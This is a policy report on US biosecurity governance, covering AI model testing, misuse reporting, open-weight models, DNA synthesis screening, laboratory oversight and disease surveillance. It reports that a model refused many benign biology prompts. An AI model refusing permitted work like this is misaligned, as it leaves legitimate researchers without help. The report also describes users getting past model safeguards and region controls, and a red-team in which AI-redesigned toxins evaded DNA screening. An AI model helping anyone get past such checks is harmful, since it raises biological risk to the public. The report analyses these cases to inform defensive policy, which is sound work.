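Only Congress can create a lasting duty for developers to have their models tested. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme and fine them at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced. Narrower biosecurity measures could instead be added to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year.

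### How developers set their own limits

There is no official definition of a dangerous biological capability, so the leading developers have written their own. They usually set a capability threshold and apply stricter safeguards to any model that reaches it. For Claude Opus 4, the threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a weapon. Anthropic never established that the model could do this, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution because the test results no longer ruled it out. OpenAI has a comparable "high" threshold for biology and warned in June 2025 that its upcoming models would reach it.

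Restricting a model before there is proof that it could help an attacker is sensible, because the proof might be an actual attack. But the company that develops the model also designs the test and judges the results, and it loses money if those results delay a product.

Developers also measure different things. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI published with its November models. One, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, measures how well a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Another measures whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. A third, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone, with harmless organisms as stand-ins. These tests are reasonable guesses about what to worry about next, but they are hard to compare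 with Anthropic's trials of virus protocols, so a regulator could not easily tell which company's model was more dangerous.

A legal duty to test models is not enough unless someone also sets a common test. The EU already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess biological risks, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers still use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

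The test would also have to be repeated, because a model's behaviour can change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular checks of models from ten developers, using 542 biology prompts. Most results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57%. The earlier figure shows how much legitimate work a cautious safeguard can block. A weakened safeguard would be just as easy to miss without repeated checks, and in this case a private group ran them.

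### Who should hear about misuse?

Unlike capability thresholds, misuse reports show what people try to do with a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the 154-page report includes five biological case studies.

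The suspects were working scientists. In the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz says they got around controls that block users in certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. In May, one of them asked Claude for help with a grant application for work that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful. Such research can lead to vaccines, but Anthropic was worried, partly because it could tell that a military research institute would do the work.

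Anthropic banned the scientists' accounts although it could not establish what they intended. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. The cases prove that scientists sought sensitive help while hiding what they were doing, but not that there was a weapons programme.

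An intelligence agency might be able to answer this question, because it might know who runs the institute, what it buys and whether its staff have worked on weapons before. The timing of a ban also matters, because the company can no longer see what a banned user is doing, and the user may switch to another model.

Anthropic passed its findings to government authorities and other AI companies. It chose what to send and to whom, and another developer could choose to send nothing. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share software vulnerabilities, but neither the order nor the September accord creates one for biological misuse. A sensible arrangement would give developers a single place to report such misuse, with the FBI taking domestic cases and the intelligence agencies taking foreign ones. CAISI could then test whether the model had given the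 user any real help.

Mandatory reporting would also flag innocent people. Vaccine researchers ask alarming questions for good reasons, and some will hide what they are working on to get past an overcautious filter. A duty to report every refused question would overwhelm the agencies with harmless cases and put scientists under suspicion. The duty would have to cover something narrower, such as concealment combined with work on a dangerous agent.

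### Legal duties or voluntary cooperation

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, want the law to require most of these safeguards. They propose a federal framework for models and automated laboratories that exceed set levels of computing power and biological capability. Developers would have to test for biological risks before release, monitor for misuse afterwards and report incidents. CAISI or a similar body would set the standards.

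They would pair these duties with rewards, including tax credits, preference in government contracts and liability safe harbours. A safe harbour protects a company from certain lawsuits if it has followed specified practices. For example, if the victims of an attack sued the developer whose model had advised the attacker, the developer could defend itself by showing that it had undergone independent audits and rigorous adversarial testing.

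The value of this protection from lawsuits depends on how much companies fear being sued. They may have little fear, because victims would struggle to prove that an attack succeeded because of a model's answer and would have failed if the attacker had used a textbook instead. If passing an easy audit were enough to qualify, the law would shield careless companies and leave victims worse off than under ordinary negligence rules.

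Nabi focuses on biological design tools, which no federal programme systematically evaluates before release. Nabi proposes that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, lead evaluations of tools above a computing threshold, and that CAISI examine them before public release. Examiners would assess whether the tool can design new pathogens, how easily users can defeat its safeguards and how much it would help people with little expertise. They could require safeguards but not block a release, and developers would have to report attempted misuse. Academic developers could get federal money to pay for evaluation.

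That last provision is good, since a university team has no compliance department. The threshold is less convincing, because Nabi would set it above the computing power used for Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3, which would exempt the tool used to create the viable phage genomes. Computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, but a small tool trained on the right data could be more dangerous than a large one. DARPA is also an odd choice to carry out continuing inspections, because it exists to fund research. CAISI would be better suited to the job, with help from the energy and defence laboratories.

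The administration prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach. There is a serious case for it, because developers know their models best and an agreement can change as fast as the technology, while a threshold written into a statute may quickly become obsolete. Companies may also share more with a partner than with a regulator who can fine them. CAISI got five major developers to accept testing without any new law.

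But cooperation covers only the developers who choose it. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. In the RAND report *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee (2026) develops a version of this for design tools, using "if-then" rules that match hazardous capabilities to policy responses. Officials would agree on the response before anyone knew whose product would trigger it, which would make it harder to bargain away later.

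The case for legal duties is strongest for access and reporting. If a developer refuses a test or keeps quiet about a dangerous user, the government may not know that it is missing anything. The case is weaker for detailed rules on safeguards, because the refusal figures show how quickly safeguards change and how much a clumsy one hinders legitimate users. A workable law could therefore require developers to notify the government of powerful models, give it access for testing, and report serious misuse, while leaving CAISI to update the tests.

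### Models that nobody can recall

Everything so far assumes that the developer still controls the model. Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights, and users can then remove the safeguards.

Holding back one company's model delays the spread of its capabilities, perhaps by only months. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, carried out for Anthropic, a competitor. The tests found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had announced in its own restricted model only five months before. Simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. These results are for hacking and do not show that the model has a biological capability. A US licensing law would not have stopped its release.

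Academic design tools also fall outside the system, because CAISI's mandate concerns commercial systems and private-sector developers, and the September accord includes six companies but no universities or research institutes. The Arc Institute, a non-profit, released Evo 2 openly and had no duty to show it to the government first. Google DeepMind consulted biosecurity experts before releasing AlphaFold 3, but it was not required to. Open release lets other scientists check and improve a tool and use it without paying, so it would make little sense to restrict every tool because a few might be dangerous.

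Design tools are also harder to evaluate than chatbots. An expert can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but a designed genome may have to be built before anyone knows whether it works. Because no regulator should build a dangerous genome, tests have to use harmless stand-ins, such as phages, and it is unclear how far the results apply to human viruses.

After release, a regulator still has some options:

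- It can test the model and publish a warning. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared about a month after the model did. For biology the full results might go only to health and security agencies, so as not to advertise what the model does best.
- It can keep the model out of government. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support evaluation at the procurement stage.
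- With a new law, it could regulate the companies that host the model. Many users rent access instead of running a large model themselves, and a host can keep records, verify customers and refuse service. Private copies would be out of reach.
- It can concentrate on the later steps, such as DNA orders and laboratory access, and prosecute people who use any tool to develop a weapon.

None of these recovers a copy, so the remaining choice is about the next model. For design tools, that choice is mostly about what data to train on. A lack of viral data limits what these tools can design, and some developers have tried to preserve that limit. According to Nabi, Evo 2's developers deliberately left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. The developers of its predecessor had also withheld viral data, but users added it back within weeks of the release.

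They could do so because the sequences were already public. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a federal office for biological data that would control access to high-risk datasets according to their sensitivity. They also want AI developers to disclose more about the biological data they train on. The office could do little about genomes that scientists have shared for decades, but it could do more about new experimental data that link changes in a virus to their effects if it set rules before laboratories published the results.

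## Who should control DNA synthesis, dangerous pathogens and laboratories?

An attacker needs a physical organism and somewhere to work with it. US criminal law bars anyone from making or keeping a biological weapon, and laboratories that hold select agents must register with the government. Nearly all other federal controls on organisms and laboratories are conditions that agencies attach to research funding, so they bind only those who accept it. A company that sells synthetic DNA to private American customers has no general federal duty to screen their orders.

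| Control | Authority | Who enforces it | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on biological weapons | 18 USC 175 | FBI and federal prosecutors | Nobody, but prosecutors must prove a weapons purpose or the lack of a peaceful one |
| Select agent rules | 42 USC 262a; 7 USC 8401 | CDC and USDA, with FBI checks on staff | Anyone whose organisms are not on the list |
| Limits on high-risk research | Funding conditions (July 2026 policy) | Funding agencies | Laboratories with no federal life sciences money |
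| Laboratory biosafety | Funding conditions (NIH Guidelines) | NIH and local biosafety committees | Most privately funded laboratories |
| Synthesis screening | Funding conditions (November 2026 policy) | NIST, HHS and funding agencies | Private buyers, and suppliers that serve only them |

### Weapons and listed pathogens

Under section 175 of title 18, anyone who knowingly makes, acquires or keeps a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers having an agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. The law applies regardless of who pays for the laboratory or where the DNA came from, which makes it the broadest of the controls. But it tends to be used late, because investigators need evidence of intent, and a person with a legitimate job in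 biology can usually offer an innocent explanation.

The select agent rules apply before anyone has done anything wrong. A laboratory must register with CDC or USDA, which run the programme together, before it can hold a listed pathogen. The FBI checks the background of each person who will have access. The laboratory must also accept inspections, get approval before it transfers an agent, and report any loss or theft. These rules bind private companies as well as universities. The genomes of some listed viruses, and genetic material coding for some listed toxins, also count as select agents (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

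A laboratory does not have to register if its organisms are not on the list, however dangerous they might be. Officials can add a new pathogen to the list only once they know about it.

Defining a pathogen by its sequence instead of its name is difficult. A 2004 law made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, punishable by at least 25 years in prison. The ban extended to derivatives sharing more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. According to Epstein and colleagues, this arguably covered vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that they might help commit a serious felony by filling an ordinary order. The government's biosecurity advisers recommended repealing the ban in 2006.

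### Research the government will not fund

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property, such as the ability to infect a new host. It can help scientists anticipate how a virus will evolve, but it can also create a virus more dangerous than the natural one. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind and called for new rules on gain-of-function research and DNA synthesis.

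The U.S. government issued its research rules first, in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). The policy bans federal funding for work on biological agents if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and the results could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and bringing back an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

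Researchers decide whether a project might be covered and attest to the answer in writing. Projects that might be covered go to a committee at the researcher's institution and then, if an agency is considering funding them, to a single federal review body, which should answer within 90 days. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project is not covered. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from further funding for up to five years.

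The policy replaces an approach that relied on lists, so it would apply to an AI-designed virus that nobody had named as soon as a federally funded team proposed to build it. The policy exempts purely computational work, such as designing the virus on a computer, unless it involves a country, institution or person the government considers a concern.

Scientists mainly complain that the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research is vaguely worded. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight but thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, an odd focus for a policy against catastrophic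 outbreaks because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

The text supports the complaint. A team that adapts a virus to mice to test a vaccine has altered the virus's host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. The ban then applies only if the work "could" seriously harm society, and two honest reviewers might disagree about that. The policy allows "potential" dangerous research after review, but under its own definition, a risk mitigation plan is not a way to allow that research. One section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, while another gives them 180. Good guidance could settle much of this, but the 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place.

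CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the ban itself. The society thinks shutting down such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, and its strategy chief would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The policy does allow for essential medical products and countermeasures, but researchers have to be confident that a reviewer will agree their project qualifies.

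Privately funded research is the larger gap. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A university that takes federal life sciences money must report dangerous privately funded work each year, but the policy does not require it to stop. A company with no federal money does not have to report such work. According to the policy, a complete ban would need a new statute.

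### Safety and security inside the laboratory

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure and release, while biosecurity means preventing theft and misuse. Select agent laboratories have binding rules on both. Elsewhere, the main instrument is the NIH Guidelines, which date from 1976 and cover work with engineered or synthetic genetic material. They call for each institution to have a biosafety committee to oversee this work.

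In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research. Covering all biohazards makes sense because a natural pathogen can escape as easily as an engineered one. But NIH cannot impose either version on laboratories that take no federal money, and no general biosafety law covers them.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) mentions an illegal laboratory, run by Chinese nationals, that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas. Funding conditions are useless against such a laboratory because its owners never apply for a grant and so never certify anything. Congress could require every laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens to register, regardless of who funds it. Some owners would fail to register, but inspectors could then act on that alone, without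 first proving a weapons plot.

### How screening works, and what AI does to it

Locks and registers for pathogens held in laboratories are not enough, because some viruses can be made without a live sample. In 2002, scientists in New York state made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA.

Suppliers screen customers by asking who they are and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. They usually screen a sequence by looking for its "best match" in a database. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says that under the 2024 federal rules, a sequence was of concern if its best match belonged to an organism or toxin on a government list, unless a harmless organism had the identical sequence.

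In October 2025, *Science* published a test of this method by a Microsoft-led team. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to produce more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 dangerous proteins, meant to change each protein's sequence while preserving its function. They ran the designs through four screening programs. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, which summarises the results, reports that versions of certain proteins got past at least one program. After a software patch, screening flagged 97% of the redesigned versions.

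The team did all of this on computers and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. A redesigned toxin may fail to fold, in which case missing it does no harm. The remaining 3% might therefore contain nothing useful to an attacker, or it might contain the designs that matter most.

A follow-up from the same group, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four patched programs on fragments of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. Developers can therefore repair screening once they know about a weakness, but they will have to do so again as design tools improve, and someone has to look for new weaknesses before attackers find them.

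Lists of organisms are weak against new designs because they record where a sequence comes from, while the danger depends on what the sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes how screening flags harmless sequences because they come from a regulated organism, and how it can miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list. AI makes the second error more worrying because someone can use a design tool to deliberately make a protein's sequence less like those of its natural relatives.

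Function-based screening would assess what a piece of DNA is likely to do in a cell or a body. A standards body such as NIST would first have to decide which functions count as dangerous. In 2006 the government's advisers found that scientists did not agree even on how to define sequences associated with select agents. Mehta and Hopkins distinguish two things that would then need measuring: what a screening program can detect and whether a given sequence is a risk. They warn that without good methods for both, a screening mandate could become a compliance exercise with little security value.

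NIST would also need a collection of test sequences that includes AI-made designs. It would have to guard that collection, since a list of what screening misses would be valuable to an attacker. It would need to do some laboratory work with harmless stand-ins to check the predictions. It would also have to decide how many false alarms are tolerable. In a test of BLAST, the leading tool for comparing sequences, an average of 34% of results wrongly flagged a similarity to pathogens or toxins. Each false alarm takes up an expert's time and delays an experiment.

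### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

Federal guidance on screening was voluntary from 2010 until April 2024, when the Biden White House issued a framework that would require researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy from suppliers that screened. From 26 April 2025, suppliers were to check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From 13 October 2026, the minimum was to drop to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers were also to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from unlisted organisms.

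Executive Order 14292 was issued nine days after the first of those dates. It required the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, by early August 2025. The office missed the deadline, even though the administration's AI Action Plan had also called for stricter screening that July. For the next 15 months, suppliers and universities did not know which rules to prepare for.

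The replacement DNA screening policy came on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes the new requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines only from "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a program that NIST has verified, check each customer's identity, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements phase in until October 2027.

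The biggest improvement is that suppliers no longer vouch for their own screening. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and algorithm that define a sequence of concern, and test the screening programs by attacking them. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that HHS, together with USDA, will publish the list of approved suppliers. The verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This partly revives a 2004 proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church for a clearinghouse that would investigate matches and look for related orders at other companies.

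Penalties fall on the buyer. A false claim of compliance can count as fraud against the government, and one violation by a researcher can count against the researcher's whole institution.

Executive Order 14292 aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, but the resulting policy only "encourages" it. A supplier that serves customers with and without federal funding may well screen them all, because running two systems is inconvenient. A supplier that serves only customers without federal funding can continue not to screen, and can undercut competitors that pay for screening.

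*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, relays several experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but points out that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, but finds some key wording unclear and thinks the length threshold leaves a gap. If NIST falls behind, there will be no verified screeners, and the October 2027 date will have little effect.

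### Benchtop machines and cloud laboratories

A benchtop synthesiser prints DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes earlier federal guidance that advised manufacturers to verify their customers and to identify dangerous sequences before a machine made them. The 2024 framework added conditions on sales, which include reporting suspicious orders for machines and taking steps to protect the machines from hackers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024).

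The November policy goes further by requiring new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. 王 reports Gronvall's objection that the many machines already in use are exempt. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Until the old machines wear out, their owners can print what they like without asking a supplier. A private owner can also buy a new machine from a manufacturer that has never joined the scheme.

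The current rules fit cloud laboratories even less well. These companies use robots to run experiments for customers who may never visit. A cloud laboratory that holds a select agent must register like any other laboratory, and section 175 applies to both the company and its customers. But the July policy on dangerous research only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funding to follow its procedures, and the November policy covers purchases of DNA and machines, not the experiments people run with them. A privately funded cloud laboratory with private customers therefore has no specific federal duty to ask what an experiment is for.

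The framework that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose for AI models would also cover automated laboratories. The simplest duty would be to verify the customer, check the materials and keep a record, as DNA suppliers already do. Cloud laboratories have an advantage over DNA suppliers because they receive the instructions for using a sequence as well as the sequence itself. Customer checks matter more when an AI agent places orders for a user, because the company needs to know which person is responsible for the work.

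### Who should enforce a mandatory rule?

Only Congress can impose screening on the whole market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June and signed by former White House officials among others, called on Congress to do so. Large DNA companies such as Twist and Ginkgo have also endorsed legislation. They already pay for screening and would like their rivals to pay too.

The bills put different agencies in charge. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023, from Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, would have had HHS write the rules. A 2025 House bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have NIST develop technical standards but would not require anyone to screen. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would put the Commerce Department in charge. Mehta and Hopkins call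 it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector.

NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January. The Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test screening programs against AI-designed sequences. The law would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer had federal funding.

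Commerce is the best available home. It already contains NIST and enforces export controls on some biological materials, so its officials are used to regulating companies. But it has few pathogen specialists, and promoting American industry is part of its mission. HHS has the specialists and helps run the select agent programme, but it also funds much of the research that screening would slow down, and Mehta and Hopkins report that staff and budget cuts have stalled important biosecurity work there. The Department of Homeland Security has the clearest security mission, but it has just broken up its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and it lost its programme for inspecting chemical plants when Congress let the law lapse in 2023.

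A workable statute would make Commerce the lead agency, have HHS and USDA advise on which sequences are dangerous, and direct reports of suspicious orders to the FBI. It should state that Commerce is responsible for the result. The 2022 biodefense plan gave DNA screening five lead agencies, which made it easy for each to wait for the others.

Legitimate researchers would bear some of the cost. In 2009 two large suppliers tried to replace expert review with a cheaper automatic check against a fixed list. They withdrew the idea within months, after critics called it less effective than what many firms already did. Suppliers still face pressure to replace expert review because its cost isn't falling along with the price of DNA. Esvelt expects the November policy alone to add a lot of work for university biosafety officers. A mandate would burden small suppliers most, since a large company can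 spread the expense over many orders.

Shared screening services could reduce that burden. Mehta and Hopkins suggest tax incentives and public NIST standards to help these services grow, so that small suppliers can rent a good screening system instead of building one. They also warn against requiring outside screening before there are enough providers. Congress could phase in the requirement and set a time limit for reviewing flagged orders, so that a vaccine project is not delayed for weeks.

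A US screening law would have considerable influence abroad, because American buyers account for roughly 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases and foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to them. But it would not affect many other companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the rest may screen without publicizing it, but a determined buyer outside the United States would have many companies to try. Gronvall adds that synthesis is only one way to obtain or alter a pathogen, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

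## Who would notice an attack, and how soon?

If someone releases a pathogen despite the controls on AI models, DNA and laboratories, the first person to notice will probably be a doctor. Air samplers or sewage tests might give an earlier alert in some places, if their operators test for that pathogen. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the United States has no system that monitors biological threats nationwide, continuously and in real time, although most of the technology for one exists.

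### The routes to an alert

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) describes most of the systems in this table as they stood in spring 2026. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give the delays for air samplers and wastewater monitoring.

| Route | Who runs it | Delay | Coverage | Can it find an unknown agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
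| Clinician's report | Doctors, who alert local or state health departments | No fixed time; a phone call can beat the electronic systems | Wherever people seek care | Yes, if the doctor finds the case odd |
| Laboratory reports | Clinical and public health laboratories, through the states to CDC | Varies | 120 nationally notifiable diseases | Rarely, because most tests are for known pathogens |
| Emergency department data | CDC with state and local partners | Near real time, once patients arrive | Over 85% of non-federal emergency departments | It can show unusual illness but not the cause |
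| Air samplers (BioWatch) | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) with local agencies | 12–36 hours after capture | Over 30 metropolitan areas, about a third of the population | No |
| Wastewater | CDC, health departments, a contractor and academic partners | Weekly data; 4–7 days ahead of a rise in COVID-19 cases | About 1,500 sites, over 140 million people | Not with most current tests |
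| Traveller testing | CDC with airports | No published figure | Eight airports | Mainly new variants of known viruses |
| Metagenomic sequencing | Separate projects, such as SecureBio's | No national standard | No national system | Yes, in principle |
| Intelligence | Intelligence agencies and the FBI | Secret | Secret | Yes, by finding the people involved |

CDC officials, outside experts and public health associations told GAO that the country still relies on "astute clinicians". A worried doctor can phone the health department about a patient before the illness has been identified. This works only if the illness looks unusual and the patient can get to a doctor.

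Emergency department data can reveal patterns that no single doctor could see. CDC receives patients' symptoms and early diagnoses from these departments and looks for unusual numbers. When bird flu was spreading in cattle, CDC watched for extra influenza activity near infected herds and asked local officials to investigate any rise. In that case, it knew which disease to look for and where. Without that information, many people have to fall ill before the numbers look unusual.

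BioWatch and most wastewater monitoring use PCR, a test that detects particular genetic sequences. PCR is cheap and sensitive, but someone has to choose the target in advance. In March 2026 the priority targets in CDC's wastewater system were COVID-19, influenza A, H5 bird flu, respiratory syncytial virus, mpox and measles. Sewage monitoring can detect infections in people who have no symptoms and never see a doctor, because they still shed traces of the virus. The airport programme tests sewage from aircraft and nasal swabs from volunteers.

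Metagenomic sequencing does not need a target chosen in advance, but it produces a long list of genetic material, most of it harmless. To work out what does not belong, analysts need a record of what is normal at the same site, which takes months or years of repeated sampling.

Only intelligence is likely to give warning before a release. An agency might learn of a suspicious purchase, or an AI company might report a user. Such intelligence is hard to combine with medical information. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that health officials are not trained to assess hostile intent, while intelligence assessments rarely use current health data. They want a permanent team at HHS, with security clearances, to bring the two kinds of information together.

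### Why CDC has to ask for data

State and local laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to one of about 3,000 health departments. The states then share the data with CDC voluntarily. Even the list of nationally notifiable diseases is set by agreement between CDC and the states' epidemiologists. Some laboratories also choose to report respiratory virus results directly to CDC.

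Public health powers in the United States belong mainly to the states, but CDC can offer them money, training and software, and it can attach conditions to the money. In 2025, GAO assembled 18 experts, who suggested adding more such conditions and placing federal surveillance specialists in state health departments.

Voluntary sharing leaves gaps in the data. CDC fills some of them with "nowcasting", which estimates the current number of cases from late and partial reports. This works tolerably for influenza, which has many years of records, but a new disease has no reporting history on which to base the estimates. Besides refusals to share data, the experts blamed late reports on burdensome federal requests, old technology and systems that cannot exchange data.

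Congress has ordered HHS to build a network that would show public health conditions in near real time, though even a finished network would include only the data that states agreed to send. GAO recommended in 2022 that HHS make the network a priority, and several of GAO's related recommendations were still open in June 2026.

Farmers have a reason not to report an infected herd, because the news can hurt sales. The Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it destroys because of bird flu but not for birds the virus has already killed, so a farmer who reports early gets more. This is one of the few arrangements in US surveillance that give people a direct financial reason to report bad news. GAO's experts suggested extending such payments to dairy farms, though they acknowledged that cattle would cost far more than chickens.

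### What failed in early 2020

COVID-19 tested nearly all of these routes at once. The virus had probably been circulating in Wuhan for weeks before China reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 31 December 2019. International rules require governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency, but nobody can enforce those rules. By late January 2020 the virus was spreading within several American cities, weeks before health authorities took action there.

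Hospital data did not reveal the virus. It arrived at the height of the influenza season, and doctors did not routinely test patients with flu-like illness for influenza, so the early cases looked like ordinary winter illness. BioWatch did not detect the virus either, because the program tests outdoor air for a short list of likely weapons and this was a new virus spreading from person to person.

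The laboratory failure was different because Chinese scientists had published the genome on 10 January, so laboratories knew what to look for. CDC developed a test, but contamination during manufacture made its results unreliable. University and commercial laboratories could have made their own, but until late February the Food and Drug Administration barred them from using such tests on patients without emergency authorisation. South Korea, which found its first case on the same day as the United States, quickly authorised tests from private laboratories and contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown.

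Sherwood-Randall and colleagues attribute the slow detection to three mistaken assumptions: that patients would appear before a disease had spread widely, that existing tests would recognise it, and that other governments would give timely warning. Better sensors, such as sewage sequencing, would help with the first two. But even billions spent on them would not prevent a repeat of the February 2020 testing shortage, which came from a faulty test and a rule that kept everyone else from replacing it.

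### BioWatch and the integration center

BioWatch has operated since 2003, but nobody has publicly established how likely it is to detect an attack. In a 2015 audit, GAO recommended that DHS delay upgrades until it had determined which types and sizes of attack the system could detect, and with what probability. DHS agreed, but GAO eventually closed the recommendation as "not implemented".

Defense Daily's *DHS Mulls BioWatch Upgrade But GAO Says Data Lacking On Detection Capabilities* reports that DHS, lacking data on what BioWatch could detect, had no sound basis for deciding whether an upgrade was worth the money. WRVO (2015), a public radio station, quotes GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, telling the *Los Angeles Times*, "You can't claim it works." DHS answered that BioWatch remained a critical part of the nation's defences. GAO's audit found that DHS could not show the samplers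 would detect an attack, but it did not prove that they would miss one.

DHS planned a replacement that would combine sensors with anomaly-detection software, but it had not yet chosen the technologies when GAO's *Biodefense* examined the plan in 2021. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) still describes workers collecting filters from more than 600 samplers every day and taking them to laboratories. The notice offers local agencies $35 million and lists nine performance measures, such as how often the samplers are running and whether filters reach the laboratory on time. These are reasonable targets for the workers who collect and deliver the filters, but a city could meet all of them and still miss an attack.

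The National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC), by contrast, has a good product but little authority. Congress created it in 2007 to combine information on people, animals, plants, food and the environment (6 U.S.C. § 195b). Agencies are supposed to use their "best efforts" to contribute. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) notes that in 2015 legal restrictions kept the center from getting raw data, and few agencies would lend it staff. It also found that the center's plans lacked clear performance measures. Yet officials at 11 of the 12 agencies GAO interviewed used the center's products, and several said they were particularly helpful early in the pandemic.

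Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call NBIC's coordinating mandate ineffective, though agencies value the center as a digest of outbreak news. The center cannot make agencies share the data that might reveal an outbreak first. DHS officials told GAO in 2026 that it does not direct its partners' activities or funding.

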